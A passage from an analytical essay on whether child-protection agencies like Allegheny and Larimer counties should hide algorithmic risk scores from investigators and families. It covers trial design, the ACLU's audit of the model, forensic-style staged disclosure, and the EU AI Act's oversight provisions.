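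*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 cases

This treats every case as independent. But some investigators substantiate more readily than others, so 20 cases from one person tell researchers less than 20 cases from different people. If each investigator handles 20 cases and the correlation between an investigator's cases is 0.05, the number must grow by a factor of

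1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs about 2,130 cases and 107 investigators, for a total of about 4,260 cases and 214 investigators. A county the size of Larimer, where about 170 workers took part in screening, would probably have too few investigators. Los Angeles opened about 30,000 investigations in 2025, and at that rate it would open the required number in less than two months.

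Researchers could use a smaller sample if they randomised cases rather than investigators, so that every investigator saw scores for some families and not for others. But investigators could then learn from the visible scores how the model ranks families and apply this to families whose scores are hidden, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done. Randomly assigning each investigator to see either all scores or none limits this problem.

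Supervisors help decide whether to open a case and could tell investigators a hidden score, so the safest approach would be to randomise whole teams and give each supervisor the same access as their investigators. With six investigators to a team and 20 cases each, the same correlation of 0.05 among all 120 cases would raise the required sample to about 7,600 cases per group. The correlation across a team is probably lower than within one investigator's caseload, so fewer cases may be enough.

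The average substantiation rate is also a poor main outcome. If seeing scores raised the rate by 5 percentage points for high-scoring families and lowered it by 5 for low-scoring ones, the average would not change. Researchers would have to plan separate tests for the upper and lower halves of the scale. If each investigator handled ten cases from each half, and the rates were again 20 and 25 percent, the trial would need about 6,320 cases in total, or around 11 weeks of investigations in Los Angeles.

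Even a clear difference would not prove bias, since a score can give investigators useful information. To distinguish bias from the use of that information, researchers could compare families just below and just above the cut-off for a score of 20, as Haim and Vaithianathan did at the boundaries between risk categories. If findings jump at the cut-off only when investigators can see the score, the investigators are probably reacting to the label.

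The trial could also measure how well the scores were hidden. After each case, investigators without access would guess the family's score and explain their guess. Researchers would compare these guesses with those of outsiders who had read the same file but did not know the agency's decisions. If the investigators guessed more accurately, and their visit notes did not explain the difference, something in the agency's procedures had probably revealed the score.

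## What does hiding a score cost, and what could be done instead?

Until someone runs such a trial, an agency that hides scores from investigators is accepting real drawbacks for children and their parents in return for a benefit that nobody has measured. The agency could avoid some of these drawbacks by changing when workers see the score, or who sees it.

### What investigators lose

An investigator can read most of the records behind a hidden score but could still miss patterns in them. Before Allegheny had its tool, call screeners had to review all the relevant records. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they still screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have put in its highest-risk group. They also screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only 1 percent of which led to foster care within two years.

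On the other hand, investigators have weeks instead of minutes, and they see the home. The comparison also favours the model because it counts later removals, which the model was built to predict.

Whether the loss matters depends on how investigators would use the score. Suppose that showing it in 1,000 cases led them to protect 5 more children in danger, but also to open 20 more unnecessary cases. Showing the score would be worthwhile if failing one endangered child did more than four times as much harm as opening one unnecessary case, which many people would accept. If showing it instead protected 1 more child and led to 50 unnecessary cases, the harm would have to be more than 50 times as great, and far fewer people would accept that. No study has estimated either effect.

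An agency can also tell the investigator the purpose of a visit without showing the score. If a screening team wants a family to be offered preventive services, it could ask the investigator to discuss them. The request would hint at a high score, but much less clearly than the number would.

### What families lose

Hiding a score from the family is a separate decision from hiding it from caseworkers. Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, that neither families nor their lawyers in Allegheny are allowed to know the score. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told them that families should have a right to everything in their file. She could not determine how the tool had affected any of her clients.

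Larimer County hid scores from investigators but planned to share them with families if it kept the tool after its trial. Thad Paul, a manager there, told reporters that the county thought it "unethical not to share the score with families".

Allegheny's rule also keeps the score from the courts, which suggests a defence of the county's position. If neither the investigator nor the judge knows the score, it forms no part of the case against the parents, and they can contest the evidence that is used. This defence is good at a removal hearing but weaker when parents object to the investigation itself, because a high score may be the main reason for it.

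The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined this problem using data and model weights obtained from the county. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU concludes that families have no meaningful way to find out that they have a score, learn which facts produced it, or dispute the score or the facts.

The audit also shows that a lawyer would learn little from a single number. In its hypothetical example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest child, but the eldest child's score puts the whole household under the high-risk protocol. A lawyer who learned only that the family was "high risk" would not know that the alleged victim had scored 5. To contest the label, the lawyer would need each child's score and the facts behind it.

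Even full disclosure might not help parents lower a score. Some of the model's predictors record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent could do nothing about a jail record unless it was false. In the data from 2010 to 2014, the jail predictor applied to 65 percent of referrals involving Black households and 40 percent of the others.

Some of a family's past eventually drops out of the score. The county says the model loses access to a child protection report once state rules require the report's deletion. An unfounded report can be deleted after a year and 120 days.

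The county and the ACLU also disagree about how public benefits affect the score. The ACLU objects that the model permanently counts parents as riskier if they were ever eligible for certain benefits. The county said in 2019 that the effect depends on who received which service, how much and how recently, and that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score. The ACLU mainly studied a version in use in 2021, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the model. A family that cannot see its score cannot tell which account applies to it.

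The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published the audit. The county's 2024 review of research on its tool does not cite the audit, but it discusses a study by Stapleton and colleagues, who held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such models. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that the groups' concerns did not appear justified, but it also called transparency the most important principle in introducing any technology. The county has published detailed reports on how the model works but keeps individual scores secret.

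An agency could show families the facts behind a score without showing the score. For Allegheny's programme for new mothers, Veale recommended letting families request all the information about them that the county had used. A parent could then point out a record that belonged to someone else. This would do little to bias an investigator, who can already see much of the same history. Veale also warned against relying on families to check a model, since those with most reason to challenge it may be least able to, so he asked the county to let outside researchers and journalists examine its models too.

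If an agency tells a parent the family's score during the investigation, the parent may mention it to the investigator. The agency could instead wait until the investigator has recorded findings. If it seeks to remove the child before then, the family's lawyer has a strong claim to see the score before the hearing. Disclosure is harder when the agency never investigates a family, because a letter about the score might be the first the family hears of the report.

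### Relying on a rule without checking it

Allegheny County said in 2019 that investigators could not access the score and that investigative practice "does not vary in any way" with it, but the county offered no test of the second claim.

The county could reply that the rule costs almost nothing and that a number investigators never see cannot anchor them. A lack of testing is not evidence that scores have leaked. But a basic check would also be cheap. Suppose the score had reached investigators in 5 percent of cases and left some trace in their notes. A reviewer who read 60 randomly chosen files would have a

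1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

chance of finding at least one example. At the county's 2017 volume of general referrals, 60 files would be a little over 1 percent of a year's investigations.

Veale notes that the county already audits how staff use Client View, the portal where they look up people's records. It could audit access to scores in the same way. Neither audit would detect a supervisor hinting at a score or a caseworker guessing it accurately.

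### Other ways to protect judgement

Agencies could protect investigators' judgement in other ways, alone or together with a rule on access to scores. Researchers have tested few of these methods, and none for its effect on investigators' findings.

| Method | How it could help | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the score | Keeps the first judgement free of the score | Any useful warning arrives later | Small gains in online experiments |
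| Lock that record | Preserves what the worker first thought | Harder to add new facts | In use for screeners, effect untested |
| Let a second worker see the score | Allows a check without telling the investigator | Reviewers' time, and their questions may hint at the score | Trials with supervisors, but not of investigators' judgement |
| Show only the family's history | Removes the number's apparent precision | Reading time, and history can also bias | No direct test |
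| Limit the model to facts workers would look up anyway | Makes the score easier to check | Possibly less accurate predictions | Related tests on past data |
| Train workers | Teaches them what the score means | Staff time | Surveys and interviews |

Douglas County's screening teams already discuss a referral before they see its score, and an investigator could work in a similar order. After the first visit, the investigator would write down what they saw and how worried they were, then open the score. But they would know the score on every later visit.

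Locking the first record lets others see how the judgement changed, though it does not make the final judgement more independent. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, multiplied the risk and safety ratings of Allegheny's screeners, each from 1 to 3, and found that screeners' decisions followed the product more closely than the score. If facts turn up late, the software could let workers add a dated entry with a reason while keeping the original.

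A second worker could compare the score with the investigator's finished findings and ask questions if the two seemed far apart. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a similar plan for screening in Douglas County. When a team recommended screening out a referral with a high score, the intake manager and an administrator would share the job of reviewing it.

Reviewers' questions could reveal the score to investigators. If reviewers sent back only files with high scores, an investigator would know that any returned file had a high score. If they also returned an equal number of files chosen at random from the rest, the investigator would know only that the file had an even chance of having a high score. The county already has one review rule that reveals nothing about the score, which requires a second supervisor to check any team decision to screen out a child under six.

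Showing only the history would give the investigator facts to examine instead of a number to accept or reject. It would not remove bias, because someone has to choose which facts go at the top of the page. A summary that listed every past allegation but left out successful treatment could be as suggestive as a score of 20. The group the researchers dropped from the Larimer trial might have shown whether this approach works, at least for screeners.

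If a model uses only facts that workers would otherwise look up, as in Larimer, workers can check the score against the file, and hiding it withholds less. The ACLU's audit refitted the Allegheny model without juvenile probation records, without behavioural health records, without the "ever" predictors, and without all three. The AUC, originally 0.739, fell by less than 0.01 each time. The audit did not test Larimer's restriction, but its results suggest that a county might lose little overall accuracy by using fewer kinds of records, although individual families' scores could still change a good deal.

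Using less data would not remove the racial gap either. For the largest households, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of referrals involving Black households and 30 percent of other referrals, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever" predictors, the gap was 15.6 points. A worker could anchor on the simpler score just as easily.

Training is the most common of these methods and perhaps the hardest to judge, because workers can feel well trained and still have to guess why a score is high. About two months after Allegheny's launch, 82 percent of the call screeners surveyed felt somewhat or very well prepared to use the tool. In the follow-up survey, all of them felt adequately prepared, and 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted. But the screeners Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted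 them. Some had rerun the tool with slightly different data to find out.

The county plans a new training module and individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken performance. If it judges performance by whether the child was later removed, the feedback could bring screeners' judgements closer to the model's scores, making screeners a less independent check on the model.

Douglas County tried a different exercise about three months before its launch. Staff judged recent calls, saw the scores and discussed whether to change their minds. They then learned what the real team had decided and what had happened to the family in the following months, so they could compare their own judgement and the score with later events. Staff said the scores had helped them to consider the family's history and think more critically, but nobody measured whether their decisions improved.

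### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a more developed version of judging first. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that examiners who had seen Mayfield's print began to find features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there.

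Linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, is meant to prevent this. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene alone and records its features, with a level of confidence in them. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner may revise the first record only within set limits and must document any change. A colleague who knows the case can hold back information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.

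A fingerprint examiner can describe a mark without knowing anything about the suspect, but an investigator making a home visit needs some history. Without it, the investigator might not realise that an adult in the home had attacked a previous worker, or that a court had barred a parent from seeing the child. The investigator also needs history to ask the right questions, such as how a child broke an arm last year.

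That history makes up much of the score, so an investigator can't start with as little context as the examiner. The history is also relevant to the investigator's judgement, whereas a confession has no bearing on whether two prints match. The examiner can return to the same mark, but an investigator sees a parent's first reaction to a question only once. If the investigator learns too late that they should have asked something, the best chance of a candid answer may be gone.

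Crime-scene work is a closer comparison, because the investigator must decide what to collect. Dror and Kukucka extended the method to such decisions in 2021. They suggested that investigators look at the scene first and record their impressions, then receive the context they need before collecting evidence. They also suggested ordering the remaining information by how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it could bias the investigator.

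Child protection could apply the same criteria. Before the first visit, the investigator would receive the allegation, any safety warnings and the facts needed to ask sensible questions. After recording the visit, they would read the full history and add to the record. The score would come last, if at all, because it could be highly suggestive and mostly repeats what the investigator has just read. The main drawback is that the full history may raise questions that need a second visit. Agencies would have to test this sequence before relying on it, since the forensic experiments did not involve families.

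### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system informs human decisions.

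The article does not mention confirmation bias, and it sets no test of whether overseers resist a wrong score. It also doesn't require agencies to show the score to everyone, so an agency could hide it from investigators as long as the staff overseeing the system could see it.

The Act does not govern how American counties use these tools. In Europe, its reach depends mainly on Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services. A benefit agency's score for deciding whether a claimant qualifies would therefore normally count as high-risk. A score for screening reports of child abuse is less certain to count, because it predicts danger to a child rather than assessing eligibility. A model that chose which families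 could receive support would fit the wording better.

Leaving the final decision to a caseworker does not take a system off the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat background checks that label job applicants as low, medium or high risk as high-risk systems, even though a person reviews the results. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as a personal risk score does. The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

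The duties for systems on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties the following July to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

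The amendment also relaxed the general duty on staff training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Agencies that use high-risk systems still have stricter duties on competence and training, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

For families and claimants, two other articles of the Act may matter more than Article 14. An agency that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Neither article expressly entitles the person to see the score.
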